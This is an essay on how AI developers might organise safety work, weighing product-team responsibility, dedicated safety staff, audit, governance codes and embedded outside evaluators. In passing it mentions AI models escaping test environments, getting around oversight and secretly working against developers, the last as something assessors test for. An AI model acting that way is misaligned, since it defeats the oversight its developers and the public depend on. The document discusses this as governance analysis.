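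Research on security champions gives the idea only qualified support. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) followed a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. They scored the teams' security practices on a standard scale and conducted 15 interviews with champions and developers. Some teams adopted far more of the practices than others. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they all felt that the company's managers and security experts gave them too little support. Five teams at one company can't show how often such programmes fail. But moving work into these development teams had not removed the need for a central team, since the champions wanted more help from the central specialists.

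### A senior officer and staff in every unit

Privacy is a closer comparison than factory safety, because protecting customers' data can conflict with revenue and depends on choices that engineers make early. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how companies organise privacy work. Their project had included more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe by the time they published *Privacy in Europe* (2013). They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name leading privacy officers, and then interviewed those officers. They also read the companies' organisation charts and internal procedures, and talked to managers and engineers who had to apply those procedures.

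The leading American companies each had a powerful and fairly autonomous chief privacy officer in senior management, often with access to the board, but they spread much of the privacy work through their business units. Senior managers in each unit were responsible for meeting privacy goals, and specially trained employees in the unit looked for problems while colleagues were still designing a product. One officer said that the central privacy team was "not responsible for compliance" and existed to help the business comply. If that officer heard bad news about a unit, he or she would have it audited. The units also helped write the privacy rules, which made it easier to hold their managers to them.

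The two arrangements seem to support each other. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Operationalizing Privacy* reports that companies were most likely to have privacy staff throughout their business units if the privacy officer was powerful enough to influence strategy. The study later grew to more than 100 interviews in five countries. Mulligan and Bamberger told Solove, another privacy scholar, that in France and Spain, where privacy officers had less standing, privacy work was more isolated from the rest of the company and centred on legal compliance. An AI developer that closed its central safety team and told product teams to take over would therefore be copying only half of what the leading companies did.

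Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* suggests why outsiders struggle with everyday work. It draws on interviews with privacy officers in American federal agencies, who had to assess new projects while colleagues were still planning them. One said that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". The researchers concluded that this daily work requires the trust of insiders, although somebody must also represent privacy in top-level decisions. A safety specialist at an AI developer could face the same problem and hear about a new source of training data only after training has begun.

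Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with good reputations and did not intend the results to represent companies in general. Much of their evidence comes from people describing systems they ran, and such interviews cannot establish whether customers' data was any safer.

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) looked at the same question from the engineers' side. Few of the engineers he interviewed at American technology companies remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work. Many thought that privacy meant encryption, or giving users a notice. Because the engineers designed the products, their narrow idea of privacy shaped those products, whatever the privacy officer believed. Waldman called his results preliminary. The two studies may both be right about the companies they covered.

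Waldman's evidence supports one part of the case for line teams, since the people who build a product largely determine how it behaves. It also shows that they can lack the knowledge to use this influence well. Adding specialists may not be enough if managers control what they work on. Waldman later conducted 125 interviews over four years for a book. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he found companies limiting the influence of their privacy staff and using the staff's work to support data collection.

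### Formal and real authority

Economic theory offers an explanation of why the people who build a product have so much influence even when somebody else has a veto. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the matter will usually accept the proposal of a subordinate who knows a great deal. The subordinate then has real authority.

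Suppose that a safety reviewer can veto any launch plan. The reviewer is well enough informed to judge 30% of cases, and the team that built the model is informed in 90%. If the two chances are independent, the cases divide as follows:

- In 30%, the reviewer understands the case and imposes her own preference.
- In 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, only the team understands the case, so she approves what it proposes.
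- In 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, neither understands it, and nothing goes ahead.

The team's preference therefore decides 63% of cases, although the reviewer can veto any of them. Those decisions can still be good. If the team and a fully informed reviewer would agree four times out of five, then in about 13% of all cases (0.63 × 0.2) she approves a plan she would have rejected with full information.

The reviewer could study more cases, but in the model the team would then investigate less, because it gains less from investigating its options when it expects her to overrule it. Suppose the veto leads the team to inform itself in only 60% of cases. The reviewer then gets her preferred outcome in 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 64%, of cases. If giving the team the final decision raised its figure back to 90%, she would get that outcome in at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, even without her veto. But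 if the team would investigate 90% of cases either way, she does better with the veto, at about 80%. The case for giving line teams the final decision therefore depends heavily on how much a veto discourages them from investigating.

Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority towards subordinates. A reviewer who covers ten teams, or who receives biology results three days before launch, will examine fewer cases and approve more on trust. A team may also tell her less because she holds a veto. If the team's aims differ sharply from hers, any information it gives her makes her more likely to overrule it.

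Several of the model's assumptions fit safety reviews imperfectly. In the model, information is all or nothing, whereas the invented company has three biology scores that point to different conclusions. The assumption that the team's and the reviewer's chances of success are independent matters less. If the reviewer fails on every case the team fails on, the team's share falls only from 63% to 60%.

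A more important assumption is that an uninformed reviewer would rather approve the team's proposal than approve nothing. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is a mediocre product, but a reviewer who fears a catastrophe may sensibly refuse anything she doesn't understand. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a note that if some options would harm the superior, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not one of them. Google DeepMind's safety case requirement works this way, because it depends on evidence the reviewer can check herself.

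The model also concerns decisions in which nobody knows the right answer at first. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with cases such as tax evasion, where everyone knows what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Much safety work is like these simpler cases. Whether engineers installed the filter on both routes is a question of fact, and frequent checks should make them more careful. Deciding whether the three biology scores reveal a real danger is closer to the decisions in the model.

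The same theory also supports limiting what line teams decide. A superior should keep the decisions on which she cannot trust a subordinate's preferences, and Aghion and Tirole observe that companies usually centralise a division's decisions when they affect other divisions or the whole firm. A catastrophic misuse of a model would mostly harm people outside the company. The team's knowledge is a good reason to have it do the analysis, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much danger the public should bear.

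### Deadlines, expertise and risks across products

Critics of line responsibility often start with schedule pressure. In the invented company, the head of the model programme has promised a launch on the 22nd, and bonuses may depend on meeting that date. The Robens committee warned that a board's good intentions are useless if managers closer to the work think only about production. Economists have also modelled how rewarding one task can draw effort away from another.

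Supporters of line responsibility reply that companies can put safety goals into performance reviews, so that a manager who ships on time but skips the tests loses pay or promotion. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed considered it essential to hold business managers responsible. Performance reviews should work well for things a company can count, such as whether a team ran its tests on time or how long it left a known weakness unfixed. They work less well for rare disasters, because a team that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe will almost always look as successful at its annual review as a team that accepts no such risk.

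Aghion and Tirole describe how General Electric's headquarters in the 1980s controlled its long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise largely left them alone. Headquarters stayed closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where uncertainty made such incentives harder to design. Dangerous capabilities in AI models are similarly uncertain, which suggests that bonuses alone are a poor way to control them.

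Limited expertise is a separate problem. A trainer of security champions interviewed for *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) said that the basic course takes only a few days, although the learning continues afterwards. That may be enough time to teach a programmer to recognise common security mistakes, but it will not teach an engineer what stops a novice from growing a virus.

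Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle, so more training may not be enough. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study of German software companies, recorded 34 mentions of problems with processes and organisation, 32 of the complexity of security, and only 5 of lack of knowledge and personnel. These counts measure how often people mentioned a problem, not how much harm it did, and people may not notice what they don't know. They still suggest that training engineers will achieve less than a company hopes if it doesn't also change its launch process.

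Embedding a specialist in the line team works better for biology. A biologist who works beside the testers can object to the test questions before anyone relies on the scores. Most companies won't have enough specialists for every team, so they would have to reserve them for the most dangerous work and use champions elsewhere. An embedded biologist who reports to the programme's manager is also under the same deadline pressure as the rest of the team.

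The hardest objection to making line teams responsible is that none of them sees the whole company's risk. An attacker could split a set of questions between the chat service and a coding product so that neither product team notices anything alarming. Risks that look small separately can also add up. If ten teams each accept an independent 1% chance of a serious incident, the company faces a nearly 10% chance of at least one. Training and bonuses do not solve this problem, because each team could do its own job well and still lack the information. Champions could meet to compare what they have seen, but somebody has to combine the usage records, add up the risks and set a limit for the whole company. Even a developer that gives its line teams most of the work therefore needs some dedicated safety staff.

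## The case for dedicated safety staff

Supporters of dedicated safety staff want specialists to describe the threats, run the tests, design the safeguards and watch for misuse, rather than just have a small central group add up the product teams' figures. They would also let no dangerous model launch until those specialists accept the evidence. They argue that severe risks are rare and that few people have the skills to assess them. They also expect people rewarded for shipping to neglect work that nobody can measure.

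### Rare events and scarce skills

A product team learns mostly from its own launches, so it learns little about disasters. Suppose a company has five product teams that each make four major releases a year, and one release in twenty shows a serious warning sign. Each team will see such a sign about once every five years, by which time many of its members will have left. Specialists who assess all twenty releases will see about one a year and can compare each with earlier ones.

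Specialists who work together can also check each other. If a company with ten teams put its three biologists on separate teams, seven teams would have no biologist, and the other three would each rely on one whose judgement no teammate was qualified to question. In a single department, the three could debate whether written exam questions are a fair test of laboratory skill.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how governments should regulate the most capable models, describes many safety practices as "still nascent" and developers as best placed to improve them, partly because they employ many of the leading researchers. Designing a better biology test can take months and may fail, so a team close to a launch will use the exam questions it already has.

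A company could accept all of this and still place its specialists inside product teams. The argument for giving them separate jobs comes from the economics of incentives.

### Two tasks competing for one person's time

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. An AI team whose bonus depended on its model scoring low on a test of dangerous biology knowledge would face a similar temptation. It could train the model to fail those particular questions, which would leave the model about as dangerous as before.

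In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a company wants two kinds of work from an employee, here called shipping and safety, and the employee decides how much effort to put into each. An extra hour of effort is equally tiring on either task. The company cannot see effort. It sees a measure of each task, which equals the effort plus a random error, and it pays a salary plus a reward for each unit of measured performance.

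The random errors make the employee's pay uncertain. Most people dislike that, so the company has to offer a higher salary to make up for it. A larger reward therefore brings more effort but also costs more in salary. If the personal cost of an amount of effort *t* is *t*²/2, the best reward for a single task is:

reward = value of a unit of effort ÷ (1 + risk aversion × variance of the measure)

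The variance describes how large the random errors tend to be. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company and risk aversion is also 1. Shipping is easy to measure, because everybody can see whether the product launched, so its variance is 0.1. Safety has a variance of 4, because years can pass before anyone can tell whether somebody's work prevented anything.

Now suppose two employees each do both jobs. If shipping pays even slightly more per unit than safety, they will spend all their time on shipping. To get some of each, the company has to pay the same reward for both tasks. Each employee's pay then depends on both errors, which have a combined variance of 4.1, and the best equal reward is 1/(1 + 4.1) = 0.196. With this cost of effort, an employee's total effort equals the reward. If each employee splits it evenly, the company gets 0.196 units of shipping and 0.196 of safety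 from the pair.

If one employee only ships and the other only does safety work, the company can set each reward separately. The shipping specialist's reward is 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the safety specialist's is 1/5 = 0.2, and each supplies effort equal to their reward. Mixing the jobs would reduce shipping effort by nearly four-fifths.

A manager in charge of the mixed jobs will notice the slow launches and can easily fix them by raising only the reward for shipping. This can end safety work without anyone deciding to abandon it. At a reward of 0.91, the two employees together supply 1.82 units of shipping and no safety work.

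The example assumes that the company needs some safety work, because of the law or because a catastrophe could ruin it. If the company cared only about the total of the two kinds of effort, it would do best to have both people ship.

The specialists do only slightly more safety work than the people with mixed jobs, 0.2 units compared with 0.196. Nearly all the gain from separating the jobs is in shipping. Separate jobs make safety work easier for the company to keep, which matters if managers would otherwise cut it, but the company will get much more of it only if it values the work more or measures it better. If it valued each unit of safety effort at 5, the specialist's reward and effort would both rise to 1. *From Principles to Rules* predicts that market incentives will push developers to underinvest in safety, and creating a safety department does not change how much the company values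 the work.

Better measurement also narrows the gap between the two arrangements. In the table, only the variance of the safety measure changes.

| Variance of the safety measure | Two people who each do both jobs | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 shipping, 0.20 safety | 0.91 shipping, 0.20 safety |
| 1 | 0.48 shipping, 0.48 safety | 0.91 shipping, 0.50 safety |
| 0.1 | 0.83 shipping, 0.83 safety | 0.91 shipping, 0.91 safety |

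The incentive argument for separate safety jobs would nearly disappear if managers could judge safety work as easily as they judge a product launch. Safety researchers who invent good ways to measure their own work would therefore weaken one of the main reasons for having a separate department.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a company dividing many small tasks between two identical people should assign each task to only one of them. It should group the hardest-to-measure tasks in one job and the easiest in the other, and give the person with the hard-to-measure job weaker performance rewards and a lighter workload. For an AI developer, this implies paying safety staff mainly by salary. Giving them shares whose price rises with each launch would bring back part of the problem that separating the jobs was meant to solve.

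A company could instead keep jobs that combine product and safety work, and stop rewarding launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so employees on a fixed salary still make some effort and will divide it as the company asks. They use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder who hurried for the bonus would neglect details that nobody measures. An AI developer racing its competitors would find it hard to stop rewarding launches, because even without bonuses, people who launch successful products tend to win promotion and praise.

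### Work that a company cannot easily separate

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely a company can sort tasks into jobs. A factory cannot give one worker the job of producing goods and another the job of producing them well. Similarly, a product engineer can write a misuse filter quickly or carefully, and the company cannot assign the care to someone else.

Some tasks also make each other easier. An engineer who has just built the route for business customers can check in minutes whether the filter covers it. If shipping work makes a safety task easier in this way, rewarding shipping can lead to more of both. The theory therefore supports moving only some jobs to dedicated safety staff. Describing threats, designing laboratory tests and judging doubtful scores are good candidates because they are hard to measure and fairly easy to separate from product work.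 Installing the filter on every route is easy to check and should stay with the people who build the routes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom draw their real cases from other kinds of work. Electronic component makers were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. These cases fit the prediction that companies use weak incentives where important work is hard to measure, but they do not test whether separate safety staff make a product safer.

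### Advocates for opposed causes

The multitask model concerns how hard people work. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives another reason for separate jobs, based on what people choose to look for. Tirole had worked through a simple version of this argument in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993).

At the invented company, an investigator gathers evidence for the chief executive, who can release the model fully on the 22nd, hold it back, or offer it to a few vetted customers as a compromise. If the evidence points only one way, the chief executive follows it. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, or none, the chief executive chooses the limited release. Because the company cannot easily describe good evidence in advance, it bases the investigator's reward on the decision. She gains only if her findings move the company away from the compromise.

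Suppose an employee is rewarded if her findings change the plan, and each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 60% of the time. If she looks only for signs of danger, she has a 60% chance of changing the plan. If she also looks for reassuring evidence, the findings cancel out when both searches succeed. The plan then changes only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. She would do twice the work for a smaller chance of reward, so she looks for only one kind of evidence.

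If each side has its own investigator, each investigator has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of winning outright. A reward of about 4.2 units for a win makes the search worthwhile for both, and the company gets both searches.

Evidence of severe danger may be harder to find than this. If each search succeeds only 30% of the time, a large enough reward will still get a single investigator to look for evidence on both sides, but she costs the company 3.5 units on average, compared with 2 for a pair of advocates. A later extension of the theory, *Partisan Advocates*, also concludes that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

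One argument for dedicated safety staff is that an AI developer should have a safety department look for reasons against a launch while the product team argues for it, much as a court hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Most safety frameworks seem to be written for specialists who act as neutral assessors instead, so a company would have to tell its staff which role it wants them to play.

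As Tirole acknowledges, advocates have no reason to reveal evidence that hurts their own side. If the safety advocate discovers that a formatting error inflated the doubtful biology score, she gains nothing by mentioning it. The company may then settle on the compromise because one side hid something and the other found nothing. That is tolerable if the compromise is safe, but much less so if it means using the model internally, with its weights weakly protected, while the argument continues.

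Two of Tirole's assumptions matter even more. The first is that a company cannot reward each useful piece of evidence directly. If it could, one investigator would do as well as two. Research staff can partly be rewarded this way, because colleagues recognise a good experiment even when it changes no decision. The second is that whoever hears the evidence makes the best decision for society. At an AI developer, that person is usually a chief executive with a commercial interest in the launch, who may hear both advocates and still give too little weight to the risk to the public.

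*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) compares advocates who search for evidence at the same time with advocates who take turns, as when European spending ministries ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns is cheaper, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found. But it takes longer or produces less evidence in the same time. A developer that sends a model to its safety staff only after the product team has finished therefore needs to add weeks to the schedule.

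### What experts favoured in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put some of these ideas to experts while the first safety frameworks were still taking shape. They invited 92 people to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied, of whom 25 worked at AI companies. The survey listed 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each practice from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These five bear most directly on internal roles:

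| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A significant fraction of staff work on safety and not on capabilities | 96% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| An internal audit team, independent of senior management, reports to the board | 86% | 6% | 0% | 51 |
| At least two people make each critical decision about a model | 84% | 3% | 8% | 38 |
| The board has a risk committee | 81% | 5% | 11% | 37 |
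| A senior executive serves as chief risk officer | 79% | 3% | 11% | 38 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because respondents agreed with nearly every practice on the list. On average, 85% agreed with a given practice. Support for having a chief risk officer was slightly below that average, although only one person disagreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. A respondent could easily support having "a significant fraction" of staff work on safety without deciding whether that meant 5% or 50%.

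Respondents also did not have to choose between arrangements. Someone who wants product teams to answer for every risk could still favour a chief risk officer to advise them. The clearest support for dedicated staff is that 96% favoured having many people work on safety, but even that question did not specify which department those people should join.

Schuett and colleagues noted at the time that, from public information, none of the companies seemed to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up board committees for safety, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does part of a chief risk officer's job. Opinion has probably also shifted on treating internal use of a model much like a public release. This was among the less popular ideas in 2023, but the escapes from test environments in 2026 have made it look far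 more important.

A larger survey followed in November 2024, when *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reported the views of 76 experts on 27 measures. Their fields ranged from AI safety and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and discrimination. They most emphasized outside scrutiny, testing before problems appear, and transparency. Either product teams or specialists could do the internal work for all three.

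### Late, unwelcome and easy to cut

Critics of separate safety departments predict that product teams will consult the safety staff only when they need an approval. At the invented company, the safety staff might first see the model on the 1st, three weeks before the launch. They would have time to rerun the written tests but not to run a laboratory study, which takes months. The company may also have already announced the launch date.

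Supporters respond by proposing that safety specialists have a right to early access. Specialists would receive a copy of the model at fixed points during training, join discussions about which scientific papers go into the training data, and finish a first assessment before any internal use. This rule is easy to check because the company can record when each copy arrived. It helps less with decisions that colleagues make in informal conversation.

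Engineers may also come to see the specialists as an obstacle, as did the product manager who compared security staff to helicopter parents. A veto makes specialists harder to ignore, but it can increase resentment and give the line team a reason to tell them less, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. If a safety lead takes the blame for a harmful launch but gets no credit for a useful one, refusing will usually be safer for her career. Some supporters would accept too many refusals in order to avoid a catastrophe. A veto would cause less friction if it covered only severe risks and the company wrote down beforehand what evidence is enough, so that the training team could start collecting it months before the launch.

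A veto is of little use to safety specialists who don't know what is going on. Specialists depend on line teams for models, usage records and news of design changes. The company can reduce this dependence by letting specialists read training logs and usage data directly and run tests on its computers without asking permission. They also need colleagues who know the systems and can explain unfamiliar logs. One way to get such colleagues is to transfer product engineers, as Anthropic did when it moved about 150 to security work in 2026.

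Safety departments are vulnerable when money or computing power runs short. A chief executive who closes one can immediately see the savings but not the accidents it would have prevented. Safety work is hard to measure, which justifies a separate department in the multitask model but also makes the department easy to cut. But outsiders and employees are much more likely to notice when a company closes a department than when engineers with mixed jobs spend fewer hours on safety.

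A protected budget is the usual remedy. The company sets the safety department's staff and share of computing power for a year or more, and only the board can reduce them. Safety staff also need protection from smaller diversions, such as a product team borrowing two researchers for the week before a launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of outside activities supports a strict rule on such borrowing. They show that when a job is hard to measure, an employer should restrict the employee's other activities more severely, and may do well to ban even a valuable one if it would take too much time. Helping with a launch is valuable, visible and likely to earn thanks, so it could easily take up too much of a safety researcher's time.

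Budgets, access and vetoes make a safety department stronger, but a strong department can end up judging its own work if its staff write the biology test, build the filter and then approve the launch. Even if their bonuses don't depend on launching on time, they will be reluctant to report flaws in their own filter.

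## The case for separating ownership, oversight and audit

Product teams that test and approve their own models judge their own work, and a powerful safety department would do the same. Some risk managers conclude that companies need not choose between the two, and would use the three lines model to separate ownership of risk, oversight and audit.

The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear, but banking supervisors were describing something similar by 1999, and regulators began recommending it widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. When Bantleon and colleagues surveyed 415 chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, 88% said they had adopted it.

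### Owners, challengers and auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The revision shortened the name from "three lines of defence", because managing risk should help an organisation reach its goals as well as protect it from loss. It gives different jobs to four groups:

- The board oversees the organisation and answers for it to outsiders.
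- The first line delivers products or services and manages the risks that come with them.
- The second line gives the first line expert help with risk, monitors its work and challenges it.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two lines and reports to the board.

Only the auditors are independent of management. The first and second lines both belong to management, and the 2020 version of the model lets a company combine their work in one job. A developer could therefore follow the model and still embed its safety specialists in the training team, as long as independent auditors checked them.

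At an AI developer, the first line would run from the research leads and product managers in charge of individual projects up to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief science officer. If two executives shared the responsibility, each could leave a risk to the other. The second line would consist mainly of risk managers and compliance lawyers under a chief risk officer. Lawyers belong in the second line if they only give advice, but deciding what the company must do is first-line work.

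The third line would be an internal audit department. Large technology companies already have one, though its auditors may rarely look at the harm AI could do to the public. Smaller AI developers tend to have plenty of people who understand the models but no auditors.

In the invented case, the board tells the head of the programme how much biological risk it will accept and gives her the staff and money to stay within that limit. The specialists show her team how to test whether a novice could get past a problem in the laboratory, and then read the results for themselves. If they disagree with her, the chief risk officer can take the dispute to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The auditor reads both sides' records and gives the directors information that does not depend on the executives they oversee.

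Separating ownership, oversight and audit could close some of the gaps in the invented company. If one manager owned the risk of misuse through every route to the model, she would have a reason to list all those routes, including the one the safeguards team missed. An auditor could also discover that a risk's official owner lacks the time or knowledge to manage it.

The argument for separating these roles is mostly theoretical, because no good study has measured whether doing so reduces harm. The closest evidence concerns only auditors. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The sample was small, and the study measured managers' impressions of risk.

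### Commitment 8 of the European code

The closest legal counterpart is Commitment 8 in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It contains the four responsibilities that METR listed: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company may allocate them to suit its own structure, but the code also describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate.

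| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product, with operational managers under them |
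| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk process and watching how well it works | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | Somebody such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function and outside help where appropriate |

The ownership row makes the people whose work creates a risk answer for it, which supports the case for line responsibility. The next row gives the specialists their own executive to protect them from the pressure of the launch schedule. Anthropic fits this awkwardly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out its policy, has also been its chief science officer. Anthropic signed the code, so it would have to give the monitoring role to another executive or show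 that its own arrangement is adequate.

The board must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Each role is likely to lack something different. The specialists who test a model compete with researchers for computing time, while an auditor needs little computing but a lot of information. The commitment also covers the company's culture, including incentives against excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the people who assess risk.

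Assurance means evidence-backed statements that a company's controls work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) interpret the commitment to mean that the company can choose who provides this assurance, but the results must reach the board or an equivalent body.

Board oversight can delay launches. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said nobody had pushed back. The group notes that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

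According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't follow the code can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. A company with no clear owner for a risk may find it harder to answer the Commission's questions.

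### California and New York

California's SB 53 contains no comparable list, so the developer decides who owns a risk, who monitors it and whether to have auditors. The law requires the largest developers to follow whatever they publish, so one of them could break the law by promising a risk owner for biology and then leaving the post empty, but not by never mentioning risk owners.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to report danger, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer moved that responsibility into its product teams, more of its staff might qualify.

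The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went slightly further than California's law, as it would have made each developer designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither state requires developers to separate the people who own a risk from the people who check it.

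OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for California and the EU, covers released models. It also covers some internal models, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It would not obviously cover biological risk from five weeks of internal use like that at the invented company.

The freedom these laws allow may not protect a company after an accident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. So a court may have to consider how OpenAI ran its safety work.

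### What internal auditors would do

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. They credit Schuett, lead author of the 2023 survey of experts, as among the first to argue that auditors at AI developers could check much more than the models themselves.

Auditors examining the invented company's model would check whether the written biology questions measure a real danger and whether the filter withstands a determined attacker. Their findings would soon go out of date, because both models and attacks change. An audit of the surrounding systems would cover who can copy the weights, whether monitoring raises an alarm and whether anyone responds. Auditors with ordinary computer security skills could do much of this work and would have a good chance of finding the second route to the model.

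A governance audit examines whether the right people made a decision with the right information. It is the cheapest of these audits because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but it can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written procedures for incidents. In 2017, hackers got in through a weakness the company knew about but had not fixed. An auditor who checked only whether the invented company's chief executive had signed the form could miss a similar failure.

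An AI company can staff internal audit with its own employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their findings. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share secrets with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018, later shared it between employees and outsiders, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

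Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at about 110 days, so there could be three releases between audits. A faster, narrower review takes six to eight weeks, at least twice as long as the hypothetical company has before its launch on the 22nd. Internal audit can therefore improve later launches but can rarely stop the current one.

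Automated checks could help with some of this. For example, a program could compare the version number of the model the testers examined with that of the model the product team is about to release. But such checks are expensive to build, and somebody has to check the program too. Frequent manual audits take safety staff away from testing models to answer auditors' questions.

The quality of an audit depends most on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor can learn how a company intends to work from its organisation charts and written procedures, and whether people follow those procedures from interviews and incident records. To judge the tests or the filter, the auditor also needs technical material such as logs, raw results and sometimes the model itself, because the one-page summary of the biology scores contains only what the chief executive was shown.

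Technical material is also the most dangerous to share. A developer can reduce the danger by letting auditors work only in a secure room, for a limited time and under observation. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, time-limited access to two models' private reasoning. If a company refuses access that an audit needs, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

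### Assessors from outside

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues, and may share details of the architecture when the need is great enough.

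Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it wants such evaluators to be able to follow decisions about training and release, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and find its blind spots. This is close to the work of internal auditors, except that METR can also inform the public.

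An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one understated how much AI research was speeding up, which its readers could not have discovered from that version alone.

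In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded and how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust its reasoning.

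OpenAI chose four organisations in November and gave each a separate task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these as pilots. The table draws on the assessors' terms and on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
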